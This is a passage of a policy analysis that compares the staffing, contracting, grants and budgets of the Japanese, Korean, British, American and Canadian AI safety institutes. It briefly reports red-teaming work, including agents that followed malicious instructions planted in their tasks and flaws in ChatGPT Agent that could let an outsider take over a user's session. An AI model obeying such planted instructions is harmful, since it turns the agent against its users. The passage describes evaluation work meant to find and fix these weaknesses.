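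American agencies can hire people for a fixed term, often up to four years, or borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The act covers people from universities, other levels of government and some non-profit organisations, for two years at first and up to four in all. (Americans call these loans "IPA assignments", but they are unrelated to Japan's IPA.) The lender and the agency agree on who pays. Commercial AI companies can't lend staff this way, which avoids a conflict of interest that J-AISI's guide allows. NIST has not published how many of US CAISI's people are on such terms.

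Ordinary US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, well above the top J-AISI grade (about $137,000 at the Cabinet Office's rate) but much less than leading AI companies pay. US CAISI's recent troubles have had more to do with who directs its work than with pay. An Associated Press story published by ABC News reports that some critics fear its findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry, now that officials on the Commerce Department's payroll have been asked to report informally to the White House. Secondees can face the same pressure from an employer who controls their next job.

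Canada can use term appointments or its Interchange programme, under which people from companies, universities and other governments work in a federal department, usually for up to three years, while remaining employees of their home organisation. For Canadian CAISI, it matters more that the people doing its work have different employers. ISED's officials are on the normal public service pay scales, while the National Research Council is a separate employer that negotiates its own pay. University researchers funded by CIFAR are employed on their universities' terms. Canada can therefore involve a well-paid professor in the institute's work without changing federal salaries, but the government can't direct that professor's research as it would an employee's.

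### What borrowed officials are good for

Secondments suit much of J-AISI's work. A guide to testing medical AI will have little effect if the health ministry ignores it. An official from that ministry knows which rules already apply and whom to persuade. When secondees return to their ministries, they take some understanding of AI testing with them. The three people in administration could also free engineers from contracts and personnel work, which would increase testing even though the secondees do none.

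The short stays are a weakness. If officials stay for 18 months on average, J-AISI has to replace eight or nine of the 13 every year. If each official needs three months to learn the job and spends the last month handing it over, those four months take up a third of a one-year stay but only a sixth of a two-year stay. Officials in security posts should stay for at least two years, because the technology changes quickly and trust with foreign partners takes time to build.

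Secondments are a poor way to build a testing team, because ministries have few machine learning engineers to lend and good reasons to keep them. The party wants foreign developers to ask J-AISI to test their models before release, which requires people who can find faults that the developers' own experts missed. J-AISI will have to hire those people or keep borrowing them from research institutes and companies. If the 13 officials arrive before the specialists, its headcount could rise by about 40 percent while its capacity to test models hardly changes.

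## What Japan and Korea do in-house and what they contract out

J-AISI's staff mostly write guides, work on standards and coordinate other people's research. Outside companies build much of its test software, and the ¥8.8 billion programme meant to strengthen the institute will pay for more such contracts. Korea AISI is better placed to do testing in-house because its host employs researchers, but it is unclear how it divides its money between staff and outside work.

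### Who does the work in METI's plan

METI begins its January 2026 plan for strengthening J-AISI by noting that the British institute develops its own evaluation tools, but it has private companies develop Japan's. IPA pays these companies under contract from its METI operating grant, as it did with the previous year's money. The plan includes no grants to universities and no amount for J-AISI's own evaluators.

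| Work | Who does it | Target by March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of security in linked AI systems, such as groups of agents | Companies | No number |
| Guide to developing and using AI agents | Presumably J-AISI | One guide |
| Tool for checking the risks of agents and other new systems | Companies | One tool |
| Datasets for training and evaluation | Companies | Three, published |
| Program for evaluating AI systems | Companies | One, published |
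| Certification of AI systems | Companies survey existing schemes | One scheme |

METI lists every product except the guide among the companies' tasks. J-AISI also has to set the specifications, run two working groups and decide whether the results are good enough. This is skilled work, but it is closer to managing a project than to testing a model.

The datasets and the program are meant to form benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. METI's categories include bias and false information, specialist fields such as healthcare and law, robotics, and jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards). Each dataset is to have one set of questions and answers for training models and a very similar set for evaluating them.

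This design will help companies that want to make their models safer, but it weakens the test. A model trained on the first set could do well on the second and still fail on questions of a different type. J-AISI could catch this with a secret set of questions, but its own staff would have to write them and run the test. METI's targets cover only datasets meant for publication.

METI funds AIST's research on robots separately, so J-AISI neither does nor buys that research. AIST already had a project of this type, which NEDO, a funding agency under METI, commissioned. The project ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered ways to evaluate and manage the safety of data, models and whole systems, according to AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement*.

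The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) includes an AIST project on human-machine teams in its annual report of activities. This is reasonable, since some J-AISI staff work on the related standards. But counting the activities in the report would overstate J-AISI's capacity, because other bodies carried out and paid for some of the research.

### IPA's contracts

IPA had been buying AI safety research for more than a year before METI wrote its plan. The earliest tender in the table below, *「多様なAIシステムにおけるAIセーフティの評価方法およびレッドチーミング手法に関する調査研究」に係る一般競争入札* (2024), was for a study of evaluation and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). IPA published it seven months after J-AISI's founding, so the Cabinet Office's remark in April 2026 that J-AISI had "recently" started to use outside companies is a little misleading.

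| Invitation to bid | Work |
|---|---|
| IPA, September 2024 | Evaluation and red-teaming methods for various AI systems |
| IPA, December 2024 | Preliminary study for an evaluation environment |
| IPA, December 2024 | Preliminary study of automated red teaming |
| IPA, February 2025 | Evaluation technology and trials with businesses |
| IPA, March 2025 | Threats to AI systems, and the rules that apply to them |
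| IPA, October 2025 | AI agents and how to evaluate them |
| IPA, February 2026 | Support for the working group on trials with businesses |
| IPA, March 2026 | Further work on the evaluation environment and its promotion |

The electronics company NEC won the preliminary study for the evaluation environment and signed a ¥47.3 million contract on 28 March 2025, according to IPA's monthly contract list, *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の契約に係る情報の公表（令和7年3月分）* (2025). The June list, *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の契約に係る情報の公表（令和7年6月分）* (2025), includes a ¥41.8 million contract with PwC Consulting to help update the government's AI guidelines for business. J-AISI and METI jointly run the study group for those guidelines.

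The two contracts add up to ¥89.1 million, or 23 percent of the ¥380 million that J-AISI received in the fiscal 2024 supplement. They are examples from a longer series, so J-AISI presumably spent more on contracts in total. The supplement may not have funded either one. IPA first invited bids for NEC's study in December 2024, for instance, before the BRIDGE board had allocated that money.

Help with a set of voluntary guidelines cost almost as much as the study for J-AISI's main test software. J-AISI's contracted work therefore includes a good deal of policy support, and counting all of its outside spending as evaluation would overstate how much testing it pays for.

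A full total would require adding up the relevant entries in IPA's monthly lists. Both of these contracts are listed under IPA's digital infrastructure centre, without J-AISI's name, so searching for the institute's name doesn't find them. Searching for AIセーフティ ("AI safety") finds the NEC contract but not the PwC one. The only reliable method is to read each month's list from autumn 2024 onwards and check the subject of every contract.

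Outside companies also help write J-AISI's guides. IPA's *一般競争入札（総合評価落札方式）に関する質問及び回答（Q&A）* (2025), which answers questions from bidders for the study of AI agents, covers the format of the contractor's two products, a report and a draft revision of an existing guide. The agency also wanted the winner to work out the typical structure of an agent, including components such as the language model and the tools it can use. J-AISI would still edit and approve the revision, but the contractor would do much of the technical thinking.

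A contractor may also have done the work behind an earlier revision. In March 2025, J-AISI added detailed procedures and a report to its guide to red teaming, based on a trial with a prototype AI system. IPA had invited bids for research on this subject six months earlier. If a contractor ran the trial, one of the few pieces of hands-on testing behind J-AISI's publications was not in-house work.

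### The tool that NEC built

The Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI could not build or run evaluations by itself, and gave two examples. One was the National Institute of Informatics' dataset. The other was a tool that automatically checks, among other things, whether an AI system gives out harmful information. NEC and other companies built the tool under contract, and J-AISI released it under its own name. The Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI had produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money.

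J-AISI's annual report describes what is evidently the same tool more favourably. According to the report, J-AISI developed an "AI safety evaluation environment" and released it as open-source software in September 2025, along with a dataset. Businesses had struggled to turn J-AISI's guides into test questions, and the tool does part of that work for them. They can use it for free or adapt it to their own systems.

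Both accounts can be correct if "developed" includes paying someone else to write the software. IPA's staff did take part. In March 2025, IPA told bidders that it would run the software itself to review its functions and interface, and asked the winner to share unfinished versions (IPA, 2025). This is a sensible way to supervise a contractor and requires some technical skill, but it is a much smaller role than designing the tests and writing the code.

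In *JAI-Trust*, a presentation from May 2026, J-AISI's director says that the tool reuses existing open-source software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, to run questions through a model and score the answers (Murakami, 2026). The Japanese additions are test data based on J-AISI's ten evaluation criteria, and questions for people to answer, such as whether a developer tracks where its data came from.

Reusing Inspect was a good decision, since a small institute would gain little from writing its own version of software that other evaluators already use. The reuse also helps explain the low price of NEC's contract, which would have paid for about three engineers for a year, assuming ¥15 million per person. The full cost of the tool may be higher, because Murakami's timetable puts a survey and a prototype before the main development, which IPA may have paid for separately.

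One drawback of using a contractor is that the people who know why a test was designed as it was, and which alternatives failed, don't work for the institute. NEC also develops its own language models, so J-AISI has to make sure that the tests don't favour them. Publishing the source code is a good safeguard, provided that someone outside NEC examines it. In October 2025, J-AISI set up a task force to comment on the tool and suggest improvements, but its roughly ten member companies are also AI businesses.

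The environment also gives J-AISI less evidence about models than its name suggests. It is intended for companies that check their own products, and they don't have to publish the results or send them to J-AISI. J-AISI would build its own testing record only if its staff used the environment on important models.

### What J-AISI's own staff produce

The Cabinet Office was slightly too harsh when it wrote that J-AISI had produced only guides. J-AISI's staff chaired the drafting committees for two Japanese AI standards, with six meetings for each, and served as secretaries for Japan's side of the international work. They also wrote an academic paper, published in June 2025, that organises attacks on AI systems that other researchers had already described. Specialists did all of this work in-house, but little of it involves testing a model.

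The joint tests abroad are better evidence of evaluation skills. The international network of institutes released reports on its second and third joint exercises at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The second evaluated models in many languages, which suits J-AISI because a test in English may miss harmful answers in Japanese. The Cabinet Office credits J-AISI with leading the network's joint testing. But the partners share the methods and the work, so a good report does not prove that any one of them could have produced it alone.

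J-AISI also takes part in a red-teaming competition in Singapore, and it invited private Japanese security companies to join the January 2026 round. This gives experience to companies that may later bid for its contracts, and it suggests that J-AISI regards them as part of Japan's testing capacity. But the annual report for fiscal 2025 does not list any evaluation of a named commercial model that J-AISI carried out by itself.

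In October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American AI company Anthropic. They agreed to share information on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to models before their release. J-AISI could make only limited use of such access until it has the staff and computers to test the models.

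### The plan to test models itself

The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to check whether people could misuse advanced models for serious harm, starting with new products from companies that have signed memoranda with it. J-AISI would test language models first, then agents and AI that controls machines. The roadmap includes tests on chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI is to build the test environment and then run evaluations, in a period ending in March 2029.

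Even then, the Cabinet Office expects J-AISI to build the environment with IPA, NICT and other partners. It also plans to list what each partner institute already does, so that J-AISI can concentrate on the gaps and, if necessary, change its agreements with them. In the consultations before the April paper, participants asked for the partners' varied research to continue. A small institute that fills gaps can avoid a lot of duplication, but it will depend on other bodies for some of its most important skills.

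The governing party proposed in December 2025 that J-AISI work with other public agencies and private organisations for the time being and build its own capacity for technical evaluation later. The fiscal 2025 supplement matches the first stage. The Cabinet Office lists a dedicated test bed and computing resources under tools that J-AISI develops itself, but the money covers only the preparatory study.

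J-AISI says it regrouped its six teams into three in 2026, including one for evaluation and research. Of the old teams, only the technology team's tasks included technical verification. The others, including the security team, mainly carried out surveys, wrote guides, handled standards or kept in touch with partners.

The new structure makes clear which part of the institute does testing and who is responsible for it. Having fewer teams may also help, since the previous six teams, in an institute of about 30 people, averaged five members each, some of them part-time. But reorganising does not add evaluators, so if the new team consists mainly of people who used to write guides and technical surveys, J-AISI will have to retrain them or hire others before it can run more tests.

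### What 60 staff would cost

J-AISI relies on contractors, but employing its own evaluators would not be too expensive. If it had 60 staff and each cost ¥15 million a year, the total would be ¥0.9 billion, about a tenth of the ¥8.8 billion programme.

The pay figure is an assumption. The share would be 7 percent at ¥10 million per person and 14 percent at ¥20 million. The programme runs for 15 months, so employing 60 people throughout at ¥15 million a year would cost ¥1.1 billion, or 13 percent. The actual cost will be lower because J-AISI had only 31 people at the start of fiscal 2026 and many of the others will join during the year.

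The ¥0.9 billion is only an estimate of J-AISI's staff costs. IPA may pay J-AISI's staff out of its ordinary operating grant, and other employers may pay some of the people they lend, in which case those salaries would not come out of the ¥8.8 billion. Some of the programme's money also goes to AIST, which makes staff costs a larger share of what remains. If J-AISI received half of the ¥8.8 billion, the ¥0.9 billion would be a fifth of its part.

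On any of these assumptions, most of the money remains, and under the METI plan it goes to contractors. J-AISI may find it hard to spend this money well. IPA as a whole signed 269 contracts worth ¥7.89 billion in fiscal 2024, according to its June 2025 procurement plan. The J-AISI programme's budget is larger than that, although it includes AIST's share.

Suppose again that half of it, ¥4.4 billion, passes through IPA, and that IPA spends it all on contracts. IPA's yearly contract spending would then rise by more than half. The money would pay for 93 contracts the size of NEC's, or three for every member of J-AISI's staff in April 2026. No institute could properly supervise that many, so IPA would have to sign much larger contracts or leave some of the money unspent.

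Tenders also take time. The one for NEC's study took 15 weeks from the first invitation to bid to the signature, almost a quarter of the new programme's 15 months. Large contracts for unfamiliar technology could easily take longer. There is a risk that J-AISI's best technical people will spend 2026 writing specifications and checking deliveries when they are supposed to be learning to test frontier models. The borrowed officials who handle contracts can take over the paperwork, but they can't judge the quality of a benchmark.

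### Research grants in Japan

J-AISI does not appear to award external research grants. METI's plan provides only for contracts, under which J-AISI specifies the work and a company does it. The annual report mentions joint research with Kyoto University on how law and standards can work together for AI, but no scheme that invites outside researchers to propose projects. Japanese researchers with an idea for a new safety test have to seek funding elsewhere, for example from NEDO or the education ministry's programme on transparency.

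IPA does have experience funding people's own ideas. In June 2025 alone it signed more than 40 contracts with individual developers chosen through open calls for proposals, each worth between about ¥1.4 million and ¥4 million. Their projects ranged from quantum computing to an app for practising the guitar, and none was about AI safety. Legally these are contracts, but they resemble small research grants because the applicants choose the subject.

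J-AISI could copy this model with fifty awards of ¥4 million, which would cost ¥200 million, or just over 2 percent of the ¥8.8 billion. The awards might also help it find people worth hiring. They would not replace contracts for software that J-AISI needs by a certain date, and someone would have to review the proposals. But outside researchers may well think of dangers that a specification written in advance leaves out.

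### South Korea

Korea AISI is organised to favour in-house testing. It has a section that runs evaluations, and its first staff came from ETRI, which mainly does research. J-AISI's host, by contrast, spends much of its contract money on cybersecurity training, computer systems and events.

The Cabinet Office nonetheless groups South Korea with the countries that rely on open-source work and the research community. This grouping comes from a Japanese official's brief summary and may partly reflect the consortium of companies, universities and research bodies around Korea AISI. It should carry less weight than evidence of who runs the Korean tests and who pays them.

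That evidence is thin. Yoo reported the director's plans for the larger 2026 budget without amounts, so it is unclear how the money is split among ETRI's staff, contracts, computing, the consortium and foreign partners. Consortium membership doesn't prove that a company pays or is paid, since a member might receive research money, contribute its own staff or only attend meetings.

Research accounts could show most of the split between the Korean institute's in-house and contracted work. Government-funded projects in Korea normally budget separately for researchers' pay, equipment, commissioned research and international joint research. If the institute has its own project at ETRI, the pay budget would show how much it spends on its own staff, and the commissioned research budget would show how much goes to universities and companies. A contract with Scale AI could be listed under international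 joint research if the company does research, or under ordinary services if it supplies data. ETRI's tender notices would show the larger purchases of software and computing.

It is similarly unclear which evaluations Korea AISI's own staff have published. Staff demonstrated a platform to a Korean reporter, which suggests practical work, but the demonstration does not show who built the platform or which models they have tested. A paper from another ETRI laboratory should not count as Korea AISI's output, and a joint report with foreign institutes should count only for the part Korea AISI carried out. The most useful evidence would be a report that names the models, describes the tests and lists Korea AISI's staff as authors.

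It is also unclear whether Korea AISI awards external research grants. Its chart lists planning and carrying out basic research, but not funding research by others. The science ministry has a separate agency, IITP, that funds information technology research at universities and companies, so the institute may have little reason to start its own grant scheme.

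## What the UK, the US and Canada do in-house and what they give in grants

UK AISI keeps most of its money in-house and gives roughly a tenth of it to outside researchers in grants. US CAISI has no open grant scheme. Its own staff test models, and companies provide access. Canada committed more than half of its institute's first C$50 million to CIFAR, which passes the money on to researchers at universities and elsewhere. None of the three depends on commercial contractors as heavily as J-AISI appears to.

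### The three British schemes

UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funds research on how AI could affect systems people depend on, such as hospitals and financial markets. The government announced the £8.5 million scheme at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first phase offered £4 million to about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The phase drew more than 300 applicants. Two public research funders, EPSRC and Innovate UK, ran the review. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and UK AISI picked the final 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

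The other £4.5 million was for later phases. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* mentions only the first 20 projects, so £8.5 million is best read as the planned total and £4 million as the most that UK AISI is known to have awarded.

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government. Universities and non-profit organisations in any country can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. UK AISI normally pays recipients monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. It has not published the number of awards, but £5 million would cover 25 of the largest grants or 100 of the smallest.

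The Alignment Project is much bigger, and funds research into making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million and added £12 million in February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

| Scheme | Opened | Money | Awards | UK AISI's own contribution |
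|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024 | £8.5 million planned, £4 million in the first phase | 20, up to £200,000 each | Presumably most or all |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | No published number, £50,000 to £200,000 each | Presumably all |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | 60, £50,000 to £1 million each | Not published |

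Other funders supplied much of the £27 million. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the project a "funding consortium" in a written answer to parliament in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several foundations, the Australian and Canadian institutes, and two other British public bodies, UKRI and ARIA. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

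UK AISI and twelve other funders together provided just under £21 million of the £27 million. The rest came from OpenAI and from Canada, which gave C$1 million (a little over £500,000). It is unclear whether the £27 million is all cash, because at the launch the UK government listed up to £5 million in AWS cloud computing credits as part of the support on offer.

### Grants as a share of UK AISI's spending

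The headline totals of the three schemes add up to £40.5 million, but they can't be meaningfully compared with UK AISI's planned budget of £66 million for 2025–26. They cover several years of payments and include the partners' money and a second phase of systemic grants that may never have happened.

UK AISI's grants for 2025–26 came to an estimated £6.5 million, or 10 percent of its budget, if it paid out half of the £5 million Challenge Fund by March 2026. If it paid out the whole fund, the share would be 14 percent. The fund's timetable allows roughly three months from application to the start of a project. Both figures include the £4 million for the 20 systemic projects. Most of that money probably fell in 2025–26, because the projects were to run for 12 months and were under way by the spring of 2025. The Alignment Project hardly affects the estimate, because UK AISI announced the awards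 on 20 February 2026, less than six weeks before the financial year ended.

Most of the alignment money will therefore count towards 2026–27 and later. The share of the budget that goes to grants depends on UK AISI's contribution, which it hasn't published. If it gave £10 million and researchers spent that evenly over two years, grants in 2026–27 would be £7.5 million, including the other half of the Challenge Fund. That is 12.5 percent of the planned £60 million. If it gave £20 million, close to the maximum, the share would be 21 percent.

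The budget itself is about to change. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI's testing and research, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives neither a period nor an amount for grants. If the money arrived evenly over the three years from 2027–28, UK AISI would have £100 million a year instead of the flat £60 million in the earlier plan. That would make its reported target of 300 staff much easier to believe, since it works out at £333,000 per person, about the same as now. Unless UK AISI also expanded its grants, their share would fall. (The same package has £165 million for AI and biosecurity, including a new laboratory, which is a separate item.)

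The 85 to 90 percent that doesn't go out in grants is not all in-house evaluation, and UK AISI has not published the split.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced plenty of results with its spending. In a recent evaluation, it compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It has also published a study in *Science*, based on large experiments, of what makes conversational AI persuasive.

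### The United States: access agreements and other people's awards

US CAISI's most important outside relationships are agreements with AI developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to examine major new models before and after release. NIST announced no payment by either side. The developers provide access to the models, and the institute pays the staff who examine them from its own budget.

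When NIST set up a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute in early 2024, more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined under cooperative research agreements. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but can't pay the partner. A university in the consortium therefore brings its own researchers or finds the money elsewhere.

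NIST funds outside AI centres. In September 2024 it awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on testing and evaluating AI. In December 2025 it put $20 million into two centres run by the non-profit organisation MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Congress let NIST spend at most $10 million on US CAISI in fiscal 2026, so the MITRE money is very unlikely to have come from the institute's allocation. The Carnegie Mellon award could have come from the fiscal 2024 allocation of up to $10 million, but it would have used more than half of that in the institute's first year. NIST's general AI funds are the more likely source.

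Grants could become a small part of US CAISI's own spending. NIST's request for fiscal 2027 includes $0.8 million for them, and the House committee wants a programme on chip security, but neither is law. For now, a sensible estimate of CAISI's own external research grants is close to zero, though it may buy some research under contract.

US CAISI's staff have produced useful evaluations on this small budget. In September 2025 they published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

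The same month, OpenAI described US CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. US CAISI had early access to the system and learned how it worked. After the release, its testers found two new security flaws that, combined with a known type of attack, could let an outsider take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

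### Canada: C$27 million through CIFAR

The Canadian government gave CIFAR C$27 million for the research programme that CIFAR runs under Canadian CAISI's name. CIFAR confirmed the amount on the day of the launch in Brooks (2024), *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. The money almost certainly comes out of the C$50 million and makes up 54 percent of it.

That leaves C$23 million for the National Research Council's projects and for the institute's own office in the ministry, ISED. The government has not said how it divides this sum. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) says the office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, work that a few people could do. If each official costs C$200,000 a year, five would cost C$5 million over five years, leaving about C$18 million for the council,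 and fifteen would cost C$15 million, leaving about C$8 million.

The council works under a memorandum of understanding with the ministry and had started 13 projects when officials wrote their briefing note for the minister. The Government of Canada lists work on deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The work on benchmarks is closest to what UK AISI's staff do.

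CIFAR's spending is easier to follow, because it announces each round of awards:

| Round | Projects | Size of each award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1 million |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, perhaps extended | C$660,000 |
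| Catalyst grants, March 2026 | 8 | Not given | Over C$1 million |

The amounts for the first two rounds come from *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) and *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (University of Waterloo, 2025). They add up to the C$2.4 million that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports for 2025. The four alignment projects are in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), and the eight newest projects are in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026).

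By the end of March 2026, after two of the five financial years, CIFAR had thus awarded a little over C$4 million, or 15 percent of its C$27 million. Some of the rest pays for running the programme, and the second round of Catalyst grants suggests that the pace is picking up, but CIFAR would have to give out money much faster to spend everything by March 2029.

Adding up the countries' grants would also count Canada's C$1 million commitment to the Alignment Project twice, because it appears in Canadian announcements as a Canadian programme and again in Britain's £27 million.

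Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 included another pledge of C$50 million for the institute, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. She reports it among the strategy's new commitments, so the institute's total may have doubled to C$100 million. But the amount is the same as in 2024, and governments sometimes announce the same money twice. A budget document with a period and a starting year would settle whether the money is new.

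Canadian CAISI has less evaluation work to show than the British and American institutes. Its mandate included testing models from the start, although a senior official told The Logic at the launch that the government had not decided whether to seek access to systems before release. Its clearest contributions have been to joint exercises, including multilingual tests led by Singapore and Britain, for which Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It also has an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere to collaborate on research and testing. The institute has not published a test of a named frontier model by its own staff alone, which is consistent with their main role of overseeing research elsewhere.

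### What in-house staff can do

Government employees can hold security clearances and work with classified material. An evaluator testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon may need to know which steps are hard, and a government will not send that information to 60 research teams in eight countries. Britain and Canada, which announced a renewed partnership in October 2026, plan to share information through Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence network they belong to with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A professor with a CIFAR grant would normally be unable to read such reporting.

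Early access to models is a weaker argument for in-house work, because AI companies also give some private testers access before a release. But a government institute gets more from its access if the same people test each new model. The AI Security Institute reports that it has privileged access to companies' development methods and supports their safety decisions. A company is unlikely to offer that to a team whose grant ends in a year. The flaws American testers found in ChatGPT Agent are good evidence that familiarity with a system helps, since the testers knew the system before they attacked it.

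Permanent staff can also repeat a measurement. UK AISI could report that open-weight models were catching up with closed models at hacking only because it had measured the gap before with comparable methods. A university group could do this too, but it would need funding for the whole period and continued access to the closed models.

The drawbacks of in-house work are cost and exposure to politics. A government that hires evaluators must pay their salaries for years, and it can reorganise or replace them when its priorities change. An institute that keeps nearly all its expertise on the government's payroll can therefore lose a lot of it quickly, and US CAISI's succession of directors in 2026 is a warning of that risk.

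### What grants can do

Grants can fund people who would never apply for a government job. The Alignment Project funds economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make model training more predictable. It also supports LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. An institute could not hire across that range and would have little use for most of these specialists full-time.

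The average alignment award is £450,000 if all £27 million goes to the 60 projects. That would pay for about three evaluators for a year at an illustrative £150,000 each, so grants are not cheap compared with staff, though they have the financial advantage that the commitment ends. A Canadian Catalyst grant is better value by this measure, because C$100,000 supports up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year at university pay.

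AI safety research is a small field, so even modest grants can matter. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the previous year's spending by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment and oversight research, at around $12 million. The British project started with more, although its money covers a longer period and includes other funders' contributions. In Canada, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the co-directors of CIFAR's programme said they wanted to build a community of AI safety specialists, which would give the government more people to hire from later.

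However, the numbers of applicants and awards only measure interest. Most of the alignment projects are less than a year old, and no institute has published an assessment of what its grants achieved compared with the same money spent on staff. Britain's results can't fully separate the two, because UK AISI's own researchers help applicants design their projects and advise them afterwards, so part of what a British grant achieves is due to in-house staff.

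That help is also a reason to doubt that grants save as many staff posts as they seem to. Someone has to choose which of 800 proposals to fund. Britain used its technical team and outside reviewers, and Canada pays CIFAR to run the selection. An institute with few specialists could give out money quickly but would struggle to tell which safety methods were promising and which were just fashionable.

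OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and UK AISI tests OpenAI's models, which creates a possible conflict of interest. The risk of biased tests seems small because the money goes to outside researchers and UK AISI has a large budget of its own. The risk would grow if the institute came to depend on developers to keep its grant programme running.

Grants are also easy to stop. In February 2026 the British government expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who planned to apply can't rely on the second round to fund a team.

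In-house staff appear better suited than grants to testing frontier models. The British and American institutes, which employ their own evaluators, have published tests of named models, while Canada's has mostly contributed to joint tests. Grants are better suited to developing methods that evaluators may use later. The Canadian government seems to have noticed the gap. In its June 2026 strategy, it promises to expand the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). If the new C$50 million is to pay for that, much of it will have to go to evaluators at the institute or the National Research Council, which received less than half of the first C$50 million.

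## Published comparisons and the figures on a common basis

UK AISI has a budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year, far more than any of the other four institutes. J-AISI is second in 2026, with a programme worth about $47 million a year. In 2025 it had the smallest known budget of the five, and it could be last again after March 2027. The published comparisons do not show this change because they use older figures or compare sums that cover different periods.

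### Two Japanese comparisons, a week apart

Japan's Cabinet Office compared three institutes in its paper of 7 April 2026. The last row below adds what each budget figure is.

| | J-AISI | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, with concurrent posts | 200 or more (September 2025) | About 30 (2024) |
| Budget | ¥380 million | £100 million (about ¥20 billion) | $10 million (about ¥1.5 billion) |
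| Nature of the budget figure | One supplementary budget, for use over 15 months | Start-up money for the earlier taskforce | Maximum for fiscal 2024 |

On these figures, the British institute has 53 times as much money as J-AISI, and US CAISI has four times as much as J-AISI. The officials concluded that J-AISI has overwhelmingly less money and fewer people than both. Their table doesn't support this for American staff, since it lists one more person at J-AISI than at US CAISI.

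The officials also left the ¥8.8 billion out of the table, although parliament had already approved it and they described it four slides later. Spread over the 15 months it covers, that money comes to ¥7 billion a year. UK AISI's planned budget for 2025–26, £66 million, is ¥13.2 billion at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, or a little less than twice as much. If only half of the ¥8.8 billion reaches J-AISI, UK AISI's budget is still less than four times as large. The officials were arguing that J-AISI needed strengthening, so it was fair to use a figure from before the increase, but that figure is badly out of date as a description of 2026.

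The Japan AI Safety Institute had published its own comparison on 31 March, covering only staff numbers: about 30 for itself, 200 for the British institute and 60 each for US CAISI and the EU AI Office. It gave no source or date for the foreign figures. Its figure for CAISI is twice the Cabinet Office's.

The US institute's staff in 2026 was much closer to 60 than to 30. The Cabinet Office dated its figure of 30 to 2024, and the figure was probably right for that year, when CSIS found that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. In the summer of 2026, Transformer reported more than three British staff for every American one, which also fits 60 far better than 30.

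The number may have fallen since March. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams under the institute's new name and describes them as small. None of them was hiring. In November the Associated Press story on ABC News mentioned departures. The calculations below use 60, the latest published total, which may be slightly too high for the end of the year.

### The comparisons of 2024

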